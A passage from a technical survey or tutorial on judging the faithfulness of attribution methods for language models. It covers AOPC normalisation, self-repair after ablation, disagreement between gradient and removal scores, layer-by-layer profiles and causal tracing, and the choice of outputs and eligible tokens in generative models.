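The first two functions are linear, so we know their correct attribution scores exactly. Removing features in the correct order still gives 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on fewer features. The difference is larger in the last two rows, where the worst possible order for the "and" function scores 0.65, higher than the best possible order for the "or" function.

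The same thing happens in real models. Edin and colleagues report that the highest possible AOPC on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC between models.

They propose rescaling each score by its limits for that model and text:

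$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the tokens can be removed, and a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, beam search builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the most extreme partial orders at each step. Rescaling the scores can change which model appears to have more faithful explanations.

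Rescaling makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make the altered texts any more natural. Edin and colleagues replace tokens with a mask token or, for GPT-2, which doesn't have one, with the end-of-text token. A search for the highest AOPC may even favour removal orders that produce especially strange texts, if those texts lower the output most.

### Redundant tokens

The "or" function also shows why leave-one-out scores can fail as a standard. Removing any one of its four features leaves the output at 1, so all four score 0, as both tokens do in the earlier function where either one suffices. Equal scores make the order of removal arbitrary. The AOPC averages about 0.42 over all orders, while the best order reaches 0.60. On this function, leave-one-out scores therefore do no better than chance, even though the test itself consists of removing features.

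The BERT results from You and colleagues look like a milder case of this. Besides correlating each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, they removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. If the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones, the gap between the two outcomes should be large.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out: sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out: full reviews | Removal gap: sentences | Removal gap: full reviews |
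|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On full film reviews, both versions of relevance propagation had more than twice the gap of leave-one-out scores. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict in several places, so removing one word often changes little. You et al. suggest that correlated words in longer texts may also explain why CP-LRP's advantage in correlation nearly disappears there. A correlation of 0.25 with leave-one-out scores is weak evidence against a method that beats those scores on a removal test.

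Researchers usually remove several tokens together to account for tokens that duplicate each other. They rarely know in advance which tokens do, but when a position mask has several 1s, the tokens at those positions are a natural group to start with.

### When other parts of the model make up for a loss

Parts inside a model can be redundant too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a baseball player played. They measured the importance of each layer's attention in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer with everything else unchanged. To find the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the rest of the model respond.

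The total effect of damaging a layer was expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the damage should also disturb the layers above. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. When the attention in layer 18 was disrupted, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

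McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and warned against concluding that a part is unimportant because removing it has little effect. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect here.

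Later researchers have disagreed about what the compensation is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a few neurons, and concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely because the compensation was so noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it isn't a reaction to damage.

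Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to a logit, and a later part always subtracts 70% of what the first adds, leaving a net contribution of 3. If we disable the first part, we lose its 10, but the subtraction of 7 stops as well, so the logit falls by only 3. It looks as if the model has repaired most of the damage, although the later part is still applying the same rule. A real backup could produce the same drop by staying idle until the first part is disabled and then adding 7.

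A single deletion can't distinguish these cases, but partial changes can. A part that always subtracts should respond in proportion to the change, while a backup should stay idle until the signal is weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons from their normal value ($\lambda=1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer:

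$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the unit works against the main neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three settings and used it to predict the settings in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. One unit in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened the main neurons and then pushed them beyond full reversal.

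This is good evidence for constant opposition on that task. But they tested only true/false judgements at one position and chose units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the explanation may not cover everything McGrath and colleagues saw.

Whether a small removal effect means weak reliance depends on which explanation is correct. If a later part of the model always cancels 70% of a contribution, the output depends only weakly on that contribution, and the small effect correctly reflects this. If a backup part compensates for the removal, the small effect understates reliance, because the model was using the first part until we disabled it.

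None of these experiments removed input tokens, which is a different case. Once "pictures" is gone from the input, a backup attention head can't read it, so the head can't make up for the loss unless another word carries the same information. Self-repair is therefore a bigger problem for researchers who intervene inside the model. If they remove the hidden state at "pictures" halfway up the network, other positions may already hold a copy of the word's grammatical number.

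Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a neuron to zero rarely puts it at the neutral midpoint, so the same procedure can remove part of a signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Blanking out a word's embedding is similarly uncontrolled, but the matched-change test, which turns "pictures" into "picture", changes one known piece of information.

### How far gradient and removal scores agree

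In Neely and colleagues' experiments, LIME represents the removal methods. On the transformer DistilBERT, its average Kendall's τ on five datasets was between 0.11 and 0.29 with integrated gradients and between 0.003 and 0.15 with DeepLIFT. On a recurrent network, LIME and integrated gradients agreed much better, with a τ of 0.65 on full film reviews, so removal and gradient methods can give similar rankings when the model is simpler.

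The difference between gradient and removal methods does not fully explain the low agreement for DistilBERT. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients agreed more with LIME, a removal method (τ = 0.29), than with DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method (τ = 0.05). Two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.04.

Neely and colleagues argue that rank correlation is a poor test. They apply six attribution methods to the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial." The heat maps look alike, and nearly all highlight "technically", but the average Kendall's τ between the methods is 0.01. Kendall's τ counts every pair of tokens, including pairs of unimportant tokens whose order is meaningless.

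We can work out how much this matters. Suppose two methods choose the same $k$ of $n$ tokens as the most important but order the tokens within each group at random. On average,

$$\tau=\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is 0.27 when the methods share three tokens out of 20, and 0.10 when they share one. The methods could therefore agree perfectly about the few words that matter and still produce many of the values for DistilBERT. Values near zero would still be hard to explain this way on short texts.

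They also question whether there is one ideal ranking that every method should find. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is hard to say which is more important. They advise practitioners to try several methods and check which explanations fit human intuition. That would help someone looking for a plausible explanation, but again, intuition may not match what the model does.

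You et al. report Pearson correlations for BERT, which also reflect the size of the scores. Even so, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with leave-one-out scores. They rescaled each text's scores to sum to one. If some texts had a negative total, dividing by it would have reversed the sign of their correlations and lowered the average. They also acknowledge that hiding tokens may push the model's inputs out of distribution. However, their BERT was fine-tuned, and in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments the kind of replacement made little difference only for the fine-tuned model.

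CP-LRP's much higher correlation on the sentences suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the approximation. You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's rule to one layer at a time and found that most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. They think the softmax step is responsible. When many attention weights are similar, the softmax's local slope is a poor guide to how much the output would change if a token were removed.

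Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found in *Matryoshka Attribution* that disagreement can depend on the part of the network. They train a score for each model component, such as an attention head or a feedforward part. At every training step, their method picks a random number $k$, largely keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components as they are, and moves the others towards their activity on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After many steps, the components that the answer depends on should score highest.

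Their ranking resembled those from exact one-at-a-time swaps and from AttnLRP. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with that ranking about feedforward parts but not about attention heads. The split was therefore between better and worse approximations, and both groups included a gradient-based method. Arora and colleagues also prove that a single step of simple gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, which makes the difference between gradients and interventions look less fundamental. These results are for components, and a token's score depends on both attention heads and feedforward parts, so we can't use them to predict which tokens a gradient method will misjudge.

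### What a disagreement can mean for a position mask

If integrated gradients give a marked token a high score but removing it barely changes the output, another token may carry the same information, as with "dull" and "wooden". Removing both tokens would test this. If the output still doesn't change, the high scores may come from the path between the baseline and the input, where the embeddings correspond to no real word.

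The opposite pattern, where a token has a low gradient score but removing it has a large effect, has two common causes. One is saturation, in which case the removal score is the better guide and the mask is probably right. The other is that removing the token damaged the sentence. Replacing the token with a natural alternative helps distinguish the two causes, as does removing a similar unmarked token for comparison.

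Sometimes the two scores have opposite signs. The slope may change direction between the original token and its replacement, or the replacement may have its own effect on the output. A researcher can try several replacements. If the sign of the removal score depends on the replacement, a single removal score isn't enough to determine whether the token supports the prediction.

Two methods can also disagree mostly about the order of the unmarked tokens. If both rank the same three marked tokens above the other 17, each has an AUROC of 1, even if the τ between their rankings is only 0.27. The low correlation in that case doesn't show that either method failed to find the marked tokens.

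Agreement between the families of methods is most informative when it contradicts the mask. If gradients, natural replacements and group removal all point to a rating such as "3 out of 10" that the annotators left unmarked, an incomplete mask is the most likely explanation. If the methods agree that a marked token has no effect, a duplicate elsewhere in the text could still explain that result.

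## What a layer-by-layer trend shows

Researchers can compare attribution scores with a position mask at the input and after every layer of a transformer. Plotting the agreement against the layer gives a layer profile. Accurate gradient scores can match the mask in the first four layers and not afterwards, even when the model's answer depends on the marked token. It can therefore be a serious mistake to infer from such a profile that the model uses the marked tokens early and then ignores them.

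### Agreement at each layer of BERT

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used 4,276 sentences from five of BLiMP's grammatical-agreement datasets, half to fine-tune BERT and half for all the tests. Fine-tuning trained BERT only to choose the right word for the gap, to make sure it used the cue. BERT's accuracy on this choice was 96% before fine-tuning and 99% after.

The paper calls its position mask a cue vector and compares it with the attribution scores at each layer, using average precision and the dot product. The dot product here equals the share of the total score that falls on the cue tokens.

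Value Zeroing, which measures how much [MASK] draws on each position within a layer, matched the cue better than the other mixing scores at every layer. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Accounting for the length of the value vectors improved the attention scores considerably, but adding the residual connection and the first normalisation step made the cue seem unimportant again. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT highlighted the cue only in the earlier layers.

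### Comparing the profiles with a probe

To find out which profile to believe, the paper trained probes to tell from the hidden state at [MASK] whether the cue was singular or plural. It measured how efficiently each layer's hidden states encode the labels:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{N\log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two), and MDL (minimum description length) is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. Random guessing gives a compression of 1. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9.

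The table gives the Spearman correlation across layers between compression and the share of score mass on the cue.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention with vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
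| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 |

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradient-based methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers. The correlations only weakly support this. Compression rises steadily from layer to layer, so anything else that rises steadily will have a correlation of nearly 1 with it. Even the layer number, which contains no information about tokens, would correlate with compression better than Value Zeroing does. With twelve independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.65 only just passes, and neighbouring layers aren't independent.

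The negative correlations are also too strong to be noise. Random scores gave correlations near zero, so a method with a correlation of −0.99 must be measuring something.

### A model with three tokens

A toy model has three positions, each holding one number. The cue is 3, the last token is 1 and a filler token is 2. The model's only layer adds the cue to the last position and changes nothing else. The output is the number at the last position, which is now 4 and does not depend on the filler.

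| | Cue | Last token | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value before the layer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × hidden state before the layer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value after the layer | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient × hidden state after the layer | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The cue has three quarters of the score before the layer and none after it. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.25, well below chance. But the output still depends heavily on the cue, since blanking it out at the input lowers the output from 4 to 1.

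Both sets of gradient scores are correct. After the layer, the model doesn't use the cue's position again, so changing the 3 there has no effect. Both sets add up to 4 because the layer has moved the 3 to the last position along with the information.

The chain rule gives the general version. Write $g_i^l$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

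$$g_i^{l-1}=\Big(\frac{\partial x_i^{l}}{\partial x_i^{l-1}}\Big)^{\!\top} g_i^{l}+\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\frac{\partial x_j^{l}}{\partial x_i^{l-1}}\Big)^{\!\top} g_j^{l}$$

The first term is the influence that stays at position $i$ for later layers to use. The sum is the influence that passes to other positions during layer $l$. For the cue in the example, the first term is 0 and the sum is 1, so its gradient is 1 before the layer and 0 after it.

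A gradient at a given layer therefore measures what the later layers still take from a position. Value Zeroing measures what one position takes from another within the layer. If we zero the cue's contribution in the example, the last position changes from 4 to 1, so Value Zeroing gives the cue a high score in the same layer in which its gradient score disappears. (We have to measure the change as a plain difference here, because the cosine distance between two positive numbers is always 0.)

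### Three correct profiles of one model

Suppose the model has four layers, and only the second adds the cue to the last position. The next table shows the results three accurate methods would give at each layer, and whether a probe could detect the cue in the last position.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × hidden state at the cue, after the layer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
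| Amount the last position takes from the cue in the layer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cue's share of the last position so far | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Probe detects the cue (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The gradient scores are exactly right, but their correlation with the probe is −1. The within-layer scores are also right, but their correlation is only 0.33 because mixing happens once and its result stays in the hidden state. So correlation with the level of probing performance is a poor test of either method.

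Comparing both with the change in probing performance would be better. In the example, the last position takes in the cue at layer 2, where the cue's gradient score also drops by 3 and the probe starts to succeed. The strongest layer-by-layer evidence for Value Zeroing on BERT is of this kind. Its agreement with the cue was higher at layers 4 and 9, where compression jumped.

BERT has many attention heads and can transfer information in several layers, so its gradient profile should fall gradually. The profile also has to end at zero, even in a BERT with random weights, because only the hidden state at [MASK] affects the output after the last layer. We would expect a falling profile if BERT moved the cue's number into [MASK] and based its answer on it.

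This explains the direction of the trend but doesn't show that the gradient scores are accurate. Gradient × input also missed most of the planted tokens that BERT was known to use. The conclusion that gradients are unreliable by layer is right in that they don't show which positions [MASK] draws on in a particular layer. But the fall in gradient scores across layers and its negative correlation with probing are not evidence that the scores are inaccurate for the quantity they do measure.

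### The comparison with blanking out words

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also tested the scores for the whole model against blank-out scores, its version of leave-one-out. For this test, it used rollout to combine the mixing scores across layers and computed the gradient-based scores at the embeddings.

Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, at only 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. DeepLIFT reached 0.07 and 0.21, and ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19.

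Correlations around 0.3 look poor, but they are hard to interpret when only one word matters. Suppose two methods always agree on the most important of $n$ tokens and order the rest at random. Their average Spearman correlation is

$$\frac{3(n-1)}{n^2-1}=\frac{3}{n+1}$$

For a ten-token sentence, this is 0.27. Value Zeroing may therefore have found the decisive word almost every time, or it may have agreed weakly with the blank-out scores across all the words. We could tell which by counting how often each method ranked the word with the largest blank-out score first.

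Either way, this result concerns the whole model. A method can rank the input words well after rollout but misrepresent a particular layer, or the reverse.

### What a hidden state contains

In the three-token model, the cue's position holds the same 3 throughout. In a transformer, context mixing also changes what each position contains.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this change in BERT. They computed how sensitive each hidden state was to each input embedding, and expressed the result as a share:

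$$c_{i,j}^{\,l}=\frac{\big\|\partial x_j^{l}/\partial x_i^{0}\big\|}{\sum_k\big\|\partial x_j^{l}/\partial x_k^{0}\big\|}$$

The most relevant case is $i=j$, the share of a hidden state's sensitivity that belongs to the token originally at its position. Across 21,723 tokens from 408 examples, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Much of the rest came from nearby words.

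These shares measure sensitivity, so a token with a share of 10.7% doesn't necessarily supply 10.7% of the information. Still, 10.7% is well above the 1.7% each token would get if the shares were equal, since the examples averaged 58 tokens. The original token usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two layers some other token contributed more in 30% of cases.

The original word is still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings, and for 93% of tokens the nearest embedding in the same text was the correct one. So a hidden state can remain recognisable as "pictures" and also contain information about "Martha". We can't tell which part of the hidden state the model uses just because we can identify the word.

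This also affects attention-based methods. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) compared attention weights with two sets of gradient-based scores on 1,800 examples. One set traced each attention head's output back to the hidden states entering that layer, and the other traced it back to the input tokens.

Attention agreed well with the first set, with a Pearson correlation above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. With the second set, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. The attention weights remained a good guide to which positions a head read, but not to which words had supplied the contents of those positions.

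BERT marks the end of a sentence with the separator token [SEP], and many heads attend mostly to special tokens such as this one. Pascual and colleagues found that [SEP] had collected general context from the text, so a head that attended to it was also getting information from the words. A position mask has a 0 at [SEP], so agreement with the mask falls when a head gets the cue's information from there.

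Brunner and colleagues had interpreted attention to [SEP] differently. They showed that in texts longer than 64 tokens, part of BERT's attention can change without affecting a head's output. After they removed that part, the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared. Both findings may hold, because Pascual and colleagues used only texts of up to 64 tokens, where this effect doesn't arise.

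### Combining the layers

Rollout gets back from positions to words by multiplying the layers' mixing matrices. If $C^l$ records how much each position takes from every other position in layer $l$, the input tokens' shares after layer $L$ are

$$R^{L}=C^{L}C^{L-1}\cdots C^{1}$$

In the four-layer model, the last position takes three quarters of its new value from the cue in layer 2 and all of its value from itself in the other layers. The product is 0.75 from layer 2 onwards, even though the last position takes nothing from the cue in layers 3 and 4.

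In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) show how much difference this makes. They scored mixing by the length of each token's contribution to a layer's output, and compared these scores with the L2 norm of gradient × input at the embeddings. The model was a BERT fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences, and the scores were for its [CLS] position.

| Spearman correlation with gradient scores | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
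|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from that layer alone | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Scores combined up to that layer | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

We can learn little about the input words from a single layer's scores, even at the top of the network, because [CLS] there attends to positions that already mix information from different words. Combining the layers nearly doubles the correlation with the gradient scores at layer 12. Because the gradient scores aren't ground truth, this shows that the two methods agree, not that either is faithful.

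The combined profile rises quickly and then flattens. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in the first few layers and adjusts their ranking only slightly later. They add that the prediction may still change. This caution matters because their scores leave out most of the feedforward computation, where a layer can change what it does with a word without taking in new information from other positions.

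Combined scores have done well on removal tests. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted probability over several amounts of removal. The average fall was 0.372 for ALTI, 0.317 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.108 for attention rollout. ALTI and attention rollout combine the layers' matrices in the same way, so the quality of those matrices matters. However, this test compares the methods at the input and doesn't show which layer's scores are right.

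### Patching hidden states

Activation patching is a more direct way to study a layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to study how the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

They ran the model three times. The first run was normal, and they recorded every hidden state. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. The third run had the same noise, but they restored one hidden state to its value from the first run and let the rest of the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is

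$$\text{IE}=P(\text{answer after restoring the state})-P(\text{answer with noise})$$

Applying this to the three-token model, with the cue set to 0 in place of noise, gives the following outputs:

| State restored | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 4 | 1 |
| Last token | 1 | 4 |

Without any restoration, the output is 1, so restoring the cue has an effect of 3 before the layer and no effect after it. Gradient × hidden state gave the same falling profile. Patching changes the computation and doesn't use gradients, so a falling profile at the cue's position is not peculiar to gradients.

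Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Meng and colleagues found large indirect effects in two places. The late site was at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, just before the model gives its answer. The early site was at the last token of the subject, where restoring the hidden state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

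The profile at the early site rises before it falls. The last token of a name starts with little information about the rest of the name, and probably gathers it in the lower layers. Feedforward parts then seem to add facts about the subject. When Meng and colleagues froze those parts at their values from the noisy run, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. A rising profile at a marked position can thus reflect information the position has gained from its neighbours and the feedforward parts, even though the token there does not change.

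A mask based on the subject's last token would also be wrong for some prompts. For "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, the decisive position was "Mitsubishi".

Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for the hidden states. The heat maps were scattered and did not show the role of the last subject token or the middle feedforward layers. This is evidence against using integrated gradients layer by layer, but it comes from comparing heat maps by eye for a few facts, without measuring agreement.

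A more recent study had better results with a simpler gradient method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to LLaDA, Dream and two models that write from left to right. LLaDA and Dream generate text by filling in masked positions and can use context on both sides. All four models had the same early and late sites. Multiplying activations by gradients picked out the same early token and layers as patching did.

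So gradients can sometimes locate important hidden states. The two studies used different gradient methods and different models, and either difference could explain their conflicting results. Researchers can run a few exact patches to check whether the gradient profile is reliable for a particular model and task.

### Where a fact is carried and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used their results to choose where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing the weights of one feedforward layer. If a layer profile shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there.

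In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well an edit at each layer made the model give a new answer. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

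In a regression predicting edit success, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure of edits at the last layer.

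But the result also held for other ways of editing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

They conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a hidden state carries information about a fact, but an edit can override that information from another layer. In the three-token model, we could raise the output from 4 to 10 by adding 6 to the cue before the layer or to the last position after it. Both edits work equally well, so the success of either one doesn't show where the original information was.

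Even an accurate layer-by-layer profile of attribution scores doesn't identify the best layer for changing the model's behaviour, and a successful edit at a layer doesn't confirm that the profile was right.

Hase and colleagues also found that individual facts can differ greatly from the average. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and a related method usually edit. An average can hide such differences. If the cue's score drops suddenly in every sentence, but at a layer that varies evenly from 1 to 12, the average will fall in a straight line even though the model does not read the cue gradually in any of the sentences.

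### Claims that a profile can support

The table lists the claims each shape supports if the method is accurate. The first column of claims applies to gradient × hidden state or patching at the marked position, and the second applies to the amount that the output position takes from the marked position in each layer.

| Profile | Gradient or patching | Mixing within a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Later layers use less of what this position holds | The output position reads this position less in later layers |
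| Rising | The position has gained information that later layers use | The output position reads this position more in later layers |
| Flat and high | Later layers still need this position | Several layers read it |
| Flat and near zero | Later layers use little from this position | The output position takes little from it directly |

None of these profiles alone shows that the model relies more or less on the original word. For gradients and patching, only the value at the embeddings concerns the word alone. The model could rely completely on the word and still produce a falling profile that starts high, or a flat mixing profile near zero if the information travels through a third position.

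Rescaling can also create a trend. If the cue's score stays at 3 while the total for all other positions falls from 6 to 1, the cue's share rises from 0.33 to 0.75. Researchers should therefore plot the unscaled scores as well as the shares.

In the Martha sentence, gradient scores for both "pictures" and "Martha" must reach zero after the last layer, so the fall for "pictures" isn't informative on its own. A difference between its curve and the curve for "Martha", the matched position, would be informative.

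Comparing the same layer in two versions of a model is easier to interpret than comparing different layers, because the layer's position in the network doesn't change. Ferreira and colleagues used this comparison to find that training a classifier to follow human highlights changed agreement only at the top of the network.

To check a profile on BERT, a researcher can run "The pictures of Martha" and "The picture of Martha" and record the hidden states. The researcher then copies the state at the noun's position from the singular sentence into the plural one after each layer in turn, and does the same at [MASK]. With twelve layers, this takes 24 patched forward passes plus the original two. If patching the noun stops having an effect well before patching [MASK] starts to have one, the noun's number must be held somewhere else in the layers between, perhaps at "of", where the position mask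 has a 0.

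## Which output and which tokens are being explained

BERT fills one gap in the Martha sentence, so it is fairly clear which output the scores explain. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A researcher explaining such an answer has to choose which output to score and which tokens can receive attribution. These choices can determine whether the scores agree with a position mask.

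### One passage and four sets of scores

Suppose a system looks up the passage "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" and a model answers "It opens at nine". The position mask is 1 at "nine" in the passage and 0 everywhere else, because that word supplies the time. The table gives invented scores and leaves out the user's question.

| Token | Mask | Logit for "nine", all tokens | Logit for "nine", passage only | "Nine" against "ten", all tokens | Whole answer, passage only |
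|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| museum | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| opens | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| at | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| nine | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| on | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sundays | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It (answer) | 0 | 0.1 | | 0 | |
| opens (answer) | 0 | 1.3 | | 0 | |
| at (answer) | 0 | 1.4 | | 0 | |
| **Share on "nine"** | | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
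| **AUROC** | | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

When every token can receive credit, more than half the credit goes to "opens at" in the answer, because a time usually follows those words. Scoring only the passage excludes them. Subtracting the logit for "ten" also removes their influence, since they make both times equally likely. In the last column, the output is the probability of all four answer tokens, and "opens" scores highest because the model copied it from the passage.

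All four sets of scores could be accurate for the same model and answer. An AUROC of 0.67 in the last column would show only that the passage also influenced the other words of the answer, not that the model got the time from somewhere else.

### The Attribution Contract

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the number being scored, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the process that generates the text, and the tokens eligible for credit. Nguyen calls this specification an Attribution Contract and describes three common ones for models that generate an answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ from left to right, given a prompt $x$.

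| Contract | Number being scored | Eligible tokens | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | Prompt and earlier answer | Nothing |
| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | Prompt | Earlier answer |
| Span-level | $\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | Prompt | Whole answer |

Text held fixed stays in the input but can't receive credit. With integrated gradients, the researcher gives those positions the same embeddings in the baseline as in the real input, so their attribution scores are 0.

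The output to be explained depends on how the model generates text. Models like LLaDA fill in masked positions over several stages, so there is no single next token to explain. A researcher might instead ask which stage determined the model's choice of "Paris" as the capital of France, and could find out by perturbing one stage at a time.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false claim. A developer computes attribution scores for the first false token, scoring the tokens in both the document and the summary so far. The words the model has just written get most of the attribution, so the developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the mistake.

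Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores may correctly show that the preceding words helped predict the next one, but the developer wanted to know which part of the document led to the false claim. That requires scoring only the document's tokens while holding the summary so far fixed. Otherwise, the developer might change how the model generates text when the real problem is a misleading sentence in the document.

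One experiment used integrated gradients to measure how much credit a model's own words receive. It tested OLMoE, a small open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. Under the local next-token contract, the model's earlier answer tokens received 29% of the absolute score on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that mark the chat format, especially the one at the start of the text. These shares aren't adjusted for the number of tokens in each part, so they can't show whether an average answer token mattered more than an average question token.

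Holding the answer fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, only 56% of their five highest-scoring prompt tokens. Deleting the answer's scores from a local map therefore doesn't produce prompt-conditioned scores. When the answer is held fixed, its words are present along the whole path from baseline to input, so the gradients come from different inputs.

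The prompt-conditioned contract also misses influence that passes through earlier output words. Suppose the document led the model to write "the defendant", and those words then led it to write "pleaded guilty". Holding "the defendant" fixed excludes this indirect influence of the document on the false claim. The span-level contract includes it, because the probability of "the defendant" is part of the score, but mixes it with the document's influence on everything else in the span.

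A removal test should use the same output and the same eligible tokens as the attribution scores. Nguyen recommends changing only the eligible tokens and measuring the probability of the original answer. In the museum example, we would change "nine" in the passage and compute the new probability of "nine" after "It opens at". If we let the model write a new answer, the words before the time might change too, and we would no longer be testing the same prediction.

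### Fixing a decision inside the model

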